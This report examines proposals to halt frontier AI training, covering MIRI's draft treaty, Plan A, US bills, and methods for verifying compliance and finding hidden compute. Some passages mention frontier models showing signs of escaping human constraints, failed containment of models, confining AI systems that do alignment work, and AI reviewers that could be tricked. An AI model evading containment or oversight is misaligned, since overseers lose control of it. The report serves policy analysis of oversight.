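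**Limits on training.** Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without telling the authorities. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to disclose the code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be capped at 10²³ FLOP. Many of those models are already on people's computers, so no treaty could stop their use, but it could prevent large improvements. The technical body could make exceptions, for example for medical technology and self-driving cars.

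Scher and colleagues limit training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and they deliberately set the limit low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ by mid-2025. As a precedent for a limit below current practice, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The AI draft is less strict in this respect because companies could keep running their existing models.

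A rule of thumb that training compute equals six times parameters times tokens is enough to classify a run. The table below uses invented sizes, and its last column uses Scher and colleagues' optimistic assumption that an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Status under the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small new model | 1 billion | 300 billion | 1.8 × 10²¹ | Free | Just over a day |
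| Medium new model | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | Needs permission | Two months |
| Further training of an existing model | 70 billion | 500 billion | 2.1 × 10²³ | Illegal | Five months |
| Very large new model | 500 billion | 33 trillion | about 10²⁶ | Illegal, at 100 times the ceiling | 200 years |

The third run would have been permissible, with approval, if the model had been new.

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 equivalents of computing capacity outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. The cluster would need two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes a serious violation on unmonitored chips impractical. The lower limit of 10²² FLOP is much easier to break, because 16 chips would pass it in about a week. The owner of a permitted cluster could complete the medium run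 in the table without asking for permission.

Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster and move it into a declared facility, where the owner could keep using it remotely. They would update their registers every 90 days, and the technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The 120-day deadline looks too short, because in a planning table Scher and colleagues expect the largest clusters to be registered on the first day and clusters of 100 chips by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year.

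**Restrictions on research.** The draft would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training spread across many small sites, and into making or designing better AI chips. Countries would have to prevent people from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this work. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think the limits on compute would soon fail without it. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, the capability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² after *t* years, where

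3^*t* = 10²⁴ / 10²² = 100, so *t* ≈ 4.2

In a little over four years, developers could achieve without approval what had previously required compute at the ceiling. A single discovery could make this happen much sooner. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress.

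**Inspections.** Monitors would check how chips in declared facilities were used. Officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, offering them asylum if necessary. A country could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

The voting rule seriously weakens this provision. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so China and the United States could each veto an inspection on its own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues expect both to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, which might well discover a violation. The country that discovered it would then have to act alone against the other.

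Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement. Non-members could still rent chips in monitored facilities, although members could end that too. Taiwan is a special case because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China does not accept it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept the agreement's principles and inspections without joining, as it does with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

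If a country appeared to be building superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The attacker would have to publish its purpose and its conditions for stopping, and the Council would review the attack. Other members would promise not to treat the attack as aggression, but a country outside the agreement could regard it as an act of war. The draft justifies pre-emptive attacks by the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter, but lawyers disagree about whether that right applies before an armed attack has occurred.

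A member could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or destroy its large clusters first and could still face an attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

These articles make the draft MIRI agreement similar to *Superintelligence Strategy*, since both ultimately depend on a credible threat to destroy data centres. But under the agreement, countries would know which training runs were forbidden and have ways to clear up a false alarm, whereas under deterrence alone, each state would have to guess how far it could go before a rival attacked.

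**Introduction in stages.** Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route, which they offer as a hypothetical path and not a recommendation:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both countries begin to track chips.
2. Officials set up secure lines of communication, exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems, and notify each other of large training runs.
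3. The two governments negotiate the limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers and governments use the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence once they can do so safely.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their proposed agreement, including that no political will for it exists. Adopting it would mean giving up the American lead in AI and many benefits of better models, and officials could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers. A member might also run a secret project. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) acknowledged that compliance is hard to verify when harmless and dangerous AI work look alike. A few researchers with ordinary computers might also find a different approach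 to AI that needs far less compute.

A member could break the agreement openly. A data centre with 100,000 H100 equivalents would reach the ceiling in under three hours, so other countries would have little time to react once its owners ignored the inspectors. If countries destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep the chips so that people could keep using existing AI. They hoped that good monitoring and willingness to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning.

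Scher and colleagues also warned that delay would weaken their plan, and it already has. They judged the plan technically sufficient if governments adopted it in late 2025, partly because models did not yet seem able to contribute much to AI research. A year later, AI does a growing share of that research, so governments would also have to monitor what existing models were working on, which Scher and colleagues consider more invasive than monitoring training and perhaps impossible. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP also restricts capabilities less than it did. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model trained with that much compute would now roughly match DeepSeek-V3, which needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues nevertheless kept the same limits in the version they presented at a conference in 2026.

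### Plan A

In July 2026, forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China reach a looser agreement. *AI 2040* describes this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the six authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

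Under Plan A, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that each side can audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan. The forecasters estimate that this would account for 98.5 per cent of all chips. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

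Companies then keep training and selling new models, but only up to a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as able as the most gifted people. Millions or billions of copies of these systems work on alignment inside data centres that they cannot leave. The scenario is mostly pacing, with a pause near the end. Semafor describes it as a temporary pause of frontier research, which omits the years of faster progress before the pause.

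MIRI's draft would stop AI well before that level. Its drafters think that early systems might be either too weak to solve alignment or too strong to trust, and they call a plan that depends on them "an irresponsible gamble". Alexander replies that Plan A does not require trustworthy systems. Guards, restricted connections and other AI systems would contain them while people extracted useful work, though he accepts that these measures would not hold a superintelligence. The two sides disagree about whether any system can be capable enough to solve alignment and still weak enough to confine. OpenAI's repeated failures to contain its models in 2026 support MIRI's caution, although they occurred in the kind of hurried commercial setting that Plan A is supposed to replace.

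Plan A also depends on finding nearly all the chips. If a country had, for illustration, a million H100 equivalents, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 15,000. On MIRI's assumptions, those chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a day. *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain.

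Plan A relies partly on threats. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes one part of it as "mutually assured compute destruction", a version of MAIM.

Critics doubt that both governments would accept the terms. Alexander thinks China would agree because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the terms that would attract China, access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to grant, and that Beijing would see an agreement that kept America decisively ahead as containment. Better verification would not settle that dispute, which is about who gains from the agreement rather than whether anyone is cheating. By late July, when Rodriguez and Cox (2026) recorded an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, he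 favoured starting with rules inside the United States and then inviting China to match them. That would avoid a negotiation at the outset, but American companies would risk losing their lead, which a joint agreement is meant to prevent.

### Where governments stand

No government is known to support a halt to frontier training. The most prominent proposal in a national legislature comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, who announced it on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) identifies Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

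*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency was operating and had rules and a process for reviewing models. A person who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The United States would also have to seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide.

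The published summary sets no compute limit for the pause, so it is unclear which training would stop. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might well find that models already on sale meet this definition. The new agency would have to supervise the destruction of any system that meets it, whereas MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use.

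*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, argues that the AI companies promised to stop if their safeguards fell behind but have taken no "meaningful steps" to keep that promise. This overlooks the two-week pause in reinforcement learning that OpenAI had disclosed in August, although such a short, voluntary pause would hardly satisfy the bill's supporters. President Trump and the Speaker of the House both oppose a moratorium, so the bill is unlikely to become law soon.

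Two other American bills stop short of halting training. Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which reached the U.S. Senate in March, would stop the construction of data centres. Companies could still train models in existing ones, so the bill would only slow the growth of compute. A U.S. Senate draft of that bill (2026) quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the call to prohibit superintelligence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* summarises a 2025 bill that would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal evaluation programme for up to seven years. The bill would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That threshold is a hundred times the limit in MIRI's agreement.

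Two international initiatives of November 2026 concern oversight of AI and would not require governments to stop training runs. On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it presides over the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists its subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants nations to agree that people must always stay in control of AI. Independent checks and shared incident reports would help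 a government that later wanted to halt training.

That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The essay is evidence that people close to the Chinese leadership are worried about the danger, but it does not commit the government to a halt.

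Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, and their governments agreed that month on a channel for AI incidents, but it does not limit training. Before the meeting, IFP, a Washington think tank, had recommended more ambitious talks, in which the two countries would write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them. In MIRI's sequence, a line of communication between officials belongs to the second stage, before the two governments begin to negotiate limits.

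## How compliance with a halt could be checked

Under a halt to frontier training, inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres were not doing forbidden work and find any undeclared ones. Checking a declared site is mostly an engineering problem, because the owner lets the inspectors in, while looking for an undeclared one is closer to police or intelligence work. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, enforcement would fail first in the search for hidden sites.

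### What declared data centres are doing

Inspectors could start counting chips tomorrow if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe visits in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure that none leave. A chip could also prove roughly where it is without a visit. Servers in known places would send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that takes *t* seconds cannot have come from further away than

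*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key, and the method fails if anyone extracts the key. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering first.

Counting chips does not show what they are doing, because the same chip can run an old model or help to train a new one. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, gives examples of what a data centre might have to prove: that its chips only run models and do not train them, that the model in use has passed certain tests, or that training uses agreed code and data.

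One way to prove such things resembles a financial audit. The owner logs every job, and inspectors re-run a random sample to see whether they get the same results. In the design set out in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, taps on the network cables capture the evidence, and the owner has to commit to the records before learning which ones the inspectors will choose. The comparison takes place on machines with no outside connection. If inspectors re-run a share *q* of the entries and the owner has falsified *m* of them, the chance of catching at least one is

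1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

Checking 1 per cent of entries would expose an owner who had falsified 300 of them about 95 per cent of the time.

The audit also has to cover nearly everything. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 equivalents, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and inspectors want to rule out a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty. In 30 days the site can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations. The share that inspectors can leave unexplained is therefore

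10²⁴ / (2.6 × 10²⁶) ≈ 0.4 per cent

A more lenient ceiling would leave more room for error.

Other methods restrict the chips or monitor them from outside. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates, whereas chips that run a finished model only need to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, with fast connections inside the group and a very slow one to the outside. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing equipment and no access to the owner's code. They are less hopeful about identifying training by its electricity use, at least when a state is trying to hide it. A more recent study by Kimpson and colleagues found that the pattern of a site's power use does distinguish training from running a finished model, but the sites were cooperative, so the method might still fail against someone determined to cheat.

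Inspectors could also read the code. Scher proposes that the owners of large monitored clusters submit their training code, so that reviewers could look for methods unknown when the halt began. A secret group might invent a better method on a few chips, but it could not use it on a monitored cluster without showing it to the inspectors. AI systems could do most of the reading and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Software companies already use similar tools to find bugs. However, inspectors would need to know that they had been given the code that actually ran, and that nobody had tricked or tampered with the AI reviewer.

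Much of this equipment does not exist yet. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at Oxford, is more optimistic, concluding that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, including building and installing special hardware. There was little sign of that effort by July 2026. Friedman points out that the AI Futures Project, in assessing its own Plan A, listed core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or behind schedule.

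If inspectors cannot tell what a data centre is doing, they can have it switched off and check that it stays off, a crude fallback that works today. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, but the public would lose the existing models that MIRI's draft tries to preserve.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Investigators would start with sales records. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced factories. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored building. Chips already sold would be harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder,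 leaving around a million unaccounted for.

Experience with American export controls is discouraging. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. The smuggling has continued, and C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, used trade and ownership records to map routes through universities and South-East Asian middlemen. These controls were harder to enforce than a joint treaty would be, because China had no duty to help. But any treaty would still have to account for the chips already smuggled.

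The largest data centres are easy to see from above. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a planned one-gigawatt site that would cover an area almost the size of Manhattan. For smaller ones, the best visible clue is the cooling equipment. The first four columns of this table follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the last assumes 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100 equivalent.

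| H100 equivalents | Power | What is visible outside | Can satellites pick it out? | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Yes, unless concealed | Under 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers on a building too small to need them | Mostly, unless concealed | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Unlikely | 12 days |
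| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning; the site fits in a 12-metre container | No | 4 months |

The 10 MW detection limit comes from a single published study, whose image classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones in its sample. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site of about 10 MW could exceed MIRI's ceiling in little more than a day.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that a cluster of 16 H100s, with its cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. It also runs day and night, unlike most businesses. A hidden cluster with its own electricity meter would therefore stand out. Utilities have found similar loads before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the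 early 2010s, and the utility cut the theft by more than 80 per cent, partly by comparing the power that entered each branch of the grid with the total recorded by the meters on that branch.

A cluster inside a larger business is harder to spot, and here Parshall falls back on random visits. About 235,000 sites in the United States use enough power to mask a cluster of 16 H100s. If *k* clusters are hidden among *N* sites, the number of visits needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one is

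*n* ≈ *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*k*))

A secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 such clusters to finish in two years. By the formula, inspectors would need about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 inspections the American workplace safety agency makes each year. Smaller runs are harder to catch because they need fewer sites. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need about 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make 24,000 visits a year. A run at MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would need only two clusters, which raises the figure to about 91,000 visits a year. Parshall's method is therefore practical for enforcing a ceiling near the current frontier, but much less so for the low one that MIRI wants.

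These figures assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the cluster, that nobody has falsified the grid data, and that the cluster does not generate its own power. Trusting the grid data is reasonable when a government is policing its own companies, but not when the government itself is hiding the project.

### How much could stay hidden, and for how long

Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100 equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They treat the million or so untraced chips as a rough outer bound and acknowledge that this range is very uncertain.

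A discussion of AI Futures Project's *Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that a Chinese effort begun a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The range is an 80 per cent interval and assumes competent work on both sides. The median is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, more than Koopmanschap and Barten's outer bound, because the scenario is set some years from now, when there are far more chips.

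The other party's main concern is the response window, the time it has to act before a secret advance becomes decisive. The AI Futures Project estimates that cutting research compute tenfold slows an explosive burst of AI progress about sixfold, with a range of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would move 36 times more slowly. The group calculates, according to Astral Codex Ten, that a country that hid 1.5 per cent of its compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate depends on better algorithms not leaking to the secret project and on compute remaining the main constraint. The second condition is uncertain because METR found that growth in compute did not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration.

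Parshall's two-year target has a different basis. A long training run can become pointless, because someone who starts later with better chips and methods finishes first. The longest run worth starting lasts

*T* = 1 / (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃)

where the three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance per dollar, algorithmic efficiency and spending. Under a strict halt Parshall assumes growth of 6, 50 and 3 per cent, which gives a *T* of about two years. At current rates it would be about four and a half months. Inspectors who find a project within that time catch it before its results are worth much to the cheat.

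Detection does not have to be certain to deter. In Parshall's model, a rational government cheats only if

probability of being caught < gain / (gain + penalty)

If a government expects to gain four times as much from cheating as it would lose by being caught, an 80 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it expects to gain nineteen times as much, the chance must be 95 per cent. Even that might not deter someone who believes superintelligence would bring permanent supremacy.

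### Why research is harder to check than training

A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips for months, but the research that makes such runs more efficient can need very few. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in their predecessors. It estimates how much compute the experiments in each improvement's original paper took. About half of the improvements needed less than the capacity of 8 H100s, and a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would also have allowed about half. Scher, who relies on this study, puts GPT-2's training compute at around 10²¹ FLOP and knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of 8 H100s in the world.

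The experiments behind the transformer, perhaps the most important of the 36 improvements, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, one H100 could repeat them in about 11 hours. A quarter of the improvements took almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Testing some of these, however, required many chips at once.

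Barnett's figures probably understate the compute that the researchers used. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, and the first paper on an idea often does not test it at full scale. The study also excludes improvements that companies kept secret. But researchers with plenty of chips had no reason to economise, and a cap would give them one. The requirements are also rising. Among improvements that took a measurable amount of computation, the total used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If the trends continue, Barnett calculates that the typical improvement would need around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. A cap might then slow research noticeably.

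Scher also cites work by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that several of the most consequential improvements give different benefits in small and large training runs. Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, likewise report that many ideas succeed in small experiments but disappoint in larger ones. A hidden group with eight chips could therefore collect promising ideas without knowing which would work at larger scale. To find out, it would need a cluster large enough to be noticed, or time on a monitored one.

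Both findings can be true, because inspectors have little hope of stopping small experiments but a better chance of stopping the tests that turn their results into a stronger model. This advantage shrinks if AI systems do the research. Scher argues that a secret project now needs both compute and rare human experts, but will need only compute once AI systems are capable enough. Scher therefore regards unknown data centres as the hardest problem, because they could run both the experiments and the AI researchers that design them.

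### Three kinds of violator

Scher lists 28 ways to check or support a ban on research, and considers three kinds of violator: secret state programmes, established laboratories and small independent groups.

A secret state programme may have its own data centres, and inspectors may not know that it exists. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective methods against it, and both are available now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding informants. It pays them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. MIRI's draft offers informants asylum, and Scher suggests including their families, which might have persuaded more Soviet weapons scientists to defect, as Pasechnik did. Nuclear treaties from SALT I to New START forbade each side to interfere with the satellites and other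 instruments the other used to monitor it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview staff, and any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice. The host has no right to refuse, though it would under MIRI's draft. No country has ever made such a demand.

Whistleblowers can report a violation only if they know about it. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that an AI workforce may keep secrets better than a human one, so a state that replaced its researchers with AI systems would have fewer potential informants. It would still need people to install and repair the machines. Parshall estimates that each cluster of 16 H100s needs a technician about once a year, and electricians and internet providers might also notice the cluster.

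Established laboratories are highly capable, but they generally obey the law and their locations are known. Scher favours automated review of their code and of the work their AI systems do. Human auditors could also work inside the laboratories full time, like the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Laboratories could also keep records for inspectors to examine, much as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare relevant activities and open their facilities' files. A cheaper measure is to have employees from several divisions regularly sign statements that their laboratory is doing no forbidden research. Scher thinks this would achieve little against a skilled liar but would give honest staff an occasion to speak up.

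Small groups, such as academics who reject the ban on principle, are the hardest to find and probably the least dangerous. Scher expects them to progress slowly, if at all, unless they discover a new approach to AI. Some may publish their results, so inspectors should read the public literature, as the International Atomic Energy Agency already does to look for undeclared nuclear work. Police could use sting operations to catch chip owners willing to rent to such groups. Governments could also keep useful tools from these groups by protecting unpublished algorithms and the weights of models that can do AI research. American law treats nuclear weapon design information as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, but an algorithm may be harder to protect because it can be a single idea that a departing employee remembers.

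### Intrusion, secrecy and false accusation

Some of Scher's 28 methods are very intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' devices, secure workplaces that ban personal phones, and polygraph tests. Scher warns that governments could use them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and prefers methods that involve people only when a machine has found something suspicious. Searches of electricity records raise similar fears. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose use suggested cannabis growing, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued. Parshall replies that searches can leave out homes, because a cluster of 16 H100s would be conspicuous in one, and that American law gives commercial customers less protection from searches. This is a fair answer for clusters of chips, but it doesn't protect researchers, whose conversations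 and notes would be the evidence.

Companies and armed forces also have secrets to protect. An inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing may be able to copy a model or learn what the military uses it for. Friedman adds that the parties would have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring hardware and each other's promise not to use inspections for spying. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, describes the aim as verifying developers' claims without compromising security or proprietary information. Isolated rooms and automated reviewers that give only a verdict are meant to achieve this. The designs leave the most sensitive steps to simple computers that each side can secure for itself. But these methods are among those that need the most development. The methods available now mostly involve letting foreigners into the building, so a halt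 that began soon would expose more secrets than one that began after several years of preparation. A government could exempt its military sites, but its rivals would then be unable to check the places where a secret programme would most likely be.

False alarms could do serious damage under a treaty that permits military attacks on violators. Parshall proposes to flag large commercial buildings whose electricity use hardly varies. In one measured sample, 6 of 796 buildings met that criterion. If the same share held for all 492,000 American buildings of that size, about 3,700 innocent owners would be flagged. If the flagged buildings also included 13 secret clusters, roughly one flag in 290 would be genuine. An estimate based on a national model of building use gives fewer than ten innocent owners, so nobody yet knows how common false alarms would be.

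An inspector in the United States can settle most such suspicions with a visit, but suspicions between rival governments can last for years, as they did over Iraq's weapons. Scher would treat a model that is better than the rules should allow as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a violation, because researchers cannot yet predict capabilities well from compute and methods. That is sensible, but the accused country would have to let the investigators in, and an innocent country with military secrets might refuse for the same reasons as a guilty one.

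## Whether a moratorium would drive AI research underground

Opponents of a moratorium fear that it would stop careful developers and leave the work to careless ones. In a 2023 essay, Nora Belrose expected that if only some countries paused, illegal laboratories would appear inside them and rent computing capacity abroad to avoid detection. The researchers who cared least about safety would join companies in other countries, perhaps working remotely. Governments outside the pause would encourage investment in AI in the hope of getting far ahead. Legal laboratories would look for loopholes, such as building models that stayed under a parameter limit but used their parameters more efficiently. Safety research would slow down because officials would first have to check whether each project might also improve capabilities.

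In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a national halt might exempt the armed forces and so push AI development from civilian companies into military programmes, with more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent work on alignment. A worldwide ban without tight enforcement would leave development to states that refused to join and to the secret programmes of states that had joined, which Bostrom calls a selection effect.

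A moratorium could reduce the total amount of AI research and still increase the danger if reckless people did the remaining work where no evaluator, journalist or rival could see it. Neither Bostrom nor Belrose estimates how likely this is. Bostrom lists it among fourteen ways a pause could backfire, and Belrose expected at least some of her predictions to be wrong.

### Work that moves to other countries

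The best evidence from AI itself comes from the American controls on chip exports to China, which began in October 2022. The controls restrict a research tool rather than the research itself, but they show how determined buyers respond to a rule enforced on only one side of a border. Chinese companies found several ways to keep using the chips.

By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought chips equivalent to about 160,000 H100s into China in 2024 and about 480,000 in 2025. The number rose partly because a tighter American export rule in April 2025 made evasion more profitable. *5G CATS* (2026) describes some of the prosecutions. On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom they accuse of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of equipment to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In an earlier case, the alleged exports had gone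 on for nearly three years. Investigators reconstructed these routes from shipping and payment records, months or years after the chips had gone. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

Other companies bought chips through subsidiaries outside China. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* relays a claim that they obtained hundreds of thousands this way. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department issued guidance that such sales need a licence wherever the subsidiary is. According to the department, this had been the rule since 2023 (Quartz, 2026), so the buyers had either broken it or read it differently.

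The simplest way around US chip export controls was to rent chips abroad. *美 정부, 中 기업의 해외 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단 추진* (황, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. An investor quoted in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) explained that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A Malaysian data centre could therefore comply fully while a customer in Shenzhen used its chips remotely. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers have since found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models, which would fit either smuggling or rental.

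On 16 November 2026 the United States tried to close this route as well. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Days earlier, 황 had listed Norway and South Africa among the countries the rule would cover, but neither is among the five. Companies that want to rent chips may turn to those two countries next.

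The controls have nevertheless kept China's share of the world's computing capacity small. At the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of it, and the share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Smuggled chips would add roughly 3 percentage points. Chinese manufacturers have not made up the difference, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. These figures exclude rented capacity, so Chinese companies can use more than they own. Washington also loosened part of the restriction in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review.

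Chinese laboratories stayed close to the frontier with a small share of the chips, only 6 to 12 months behind by Amodei's estimate. This suggests that a shortage of chips may not stop a country outside a moratorium. However, the American government accuses Chinese laboratories of training their systems to imitate American models. If they do, an American pause would slow them by leaving them no newer models to imitate, though nobody knows by how much.

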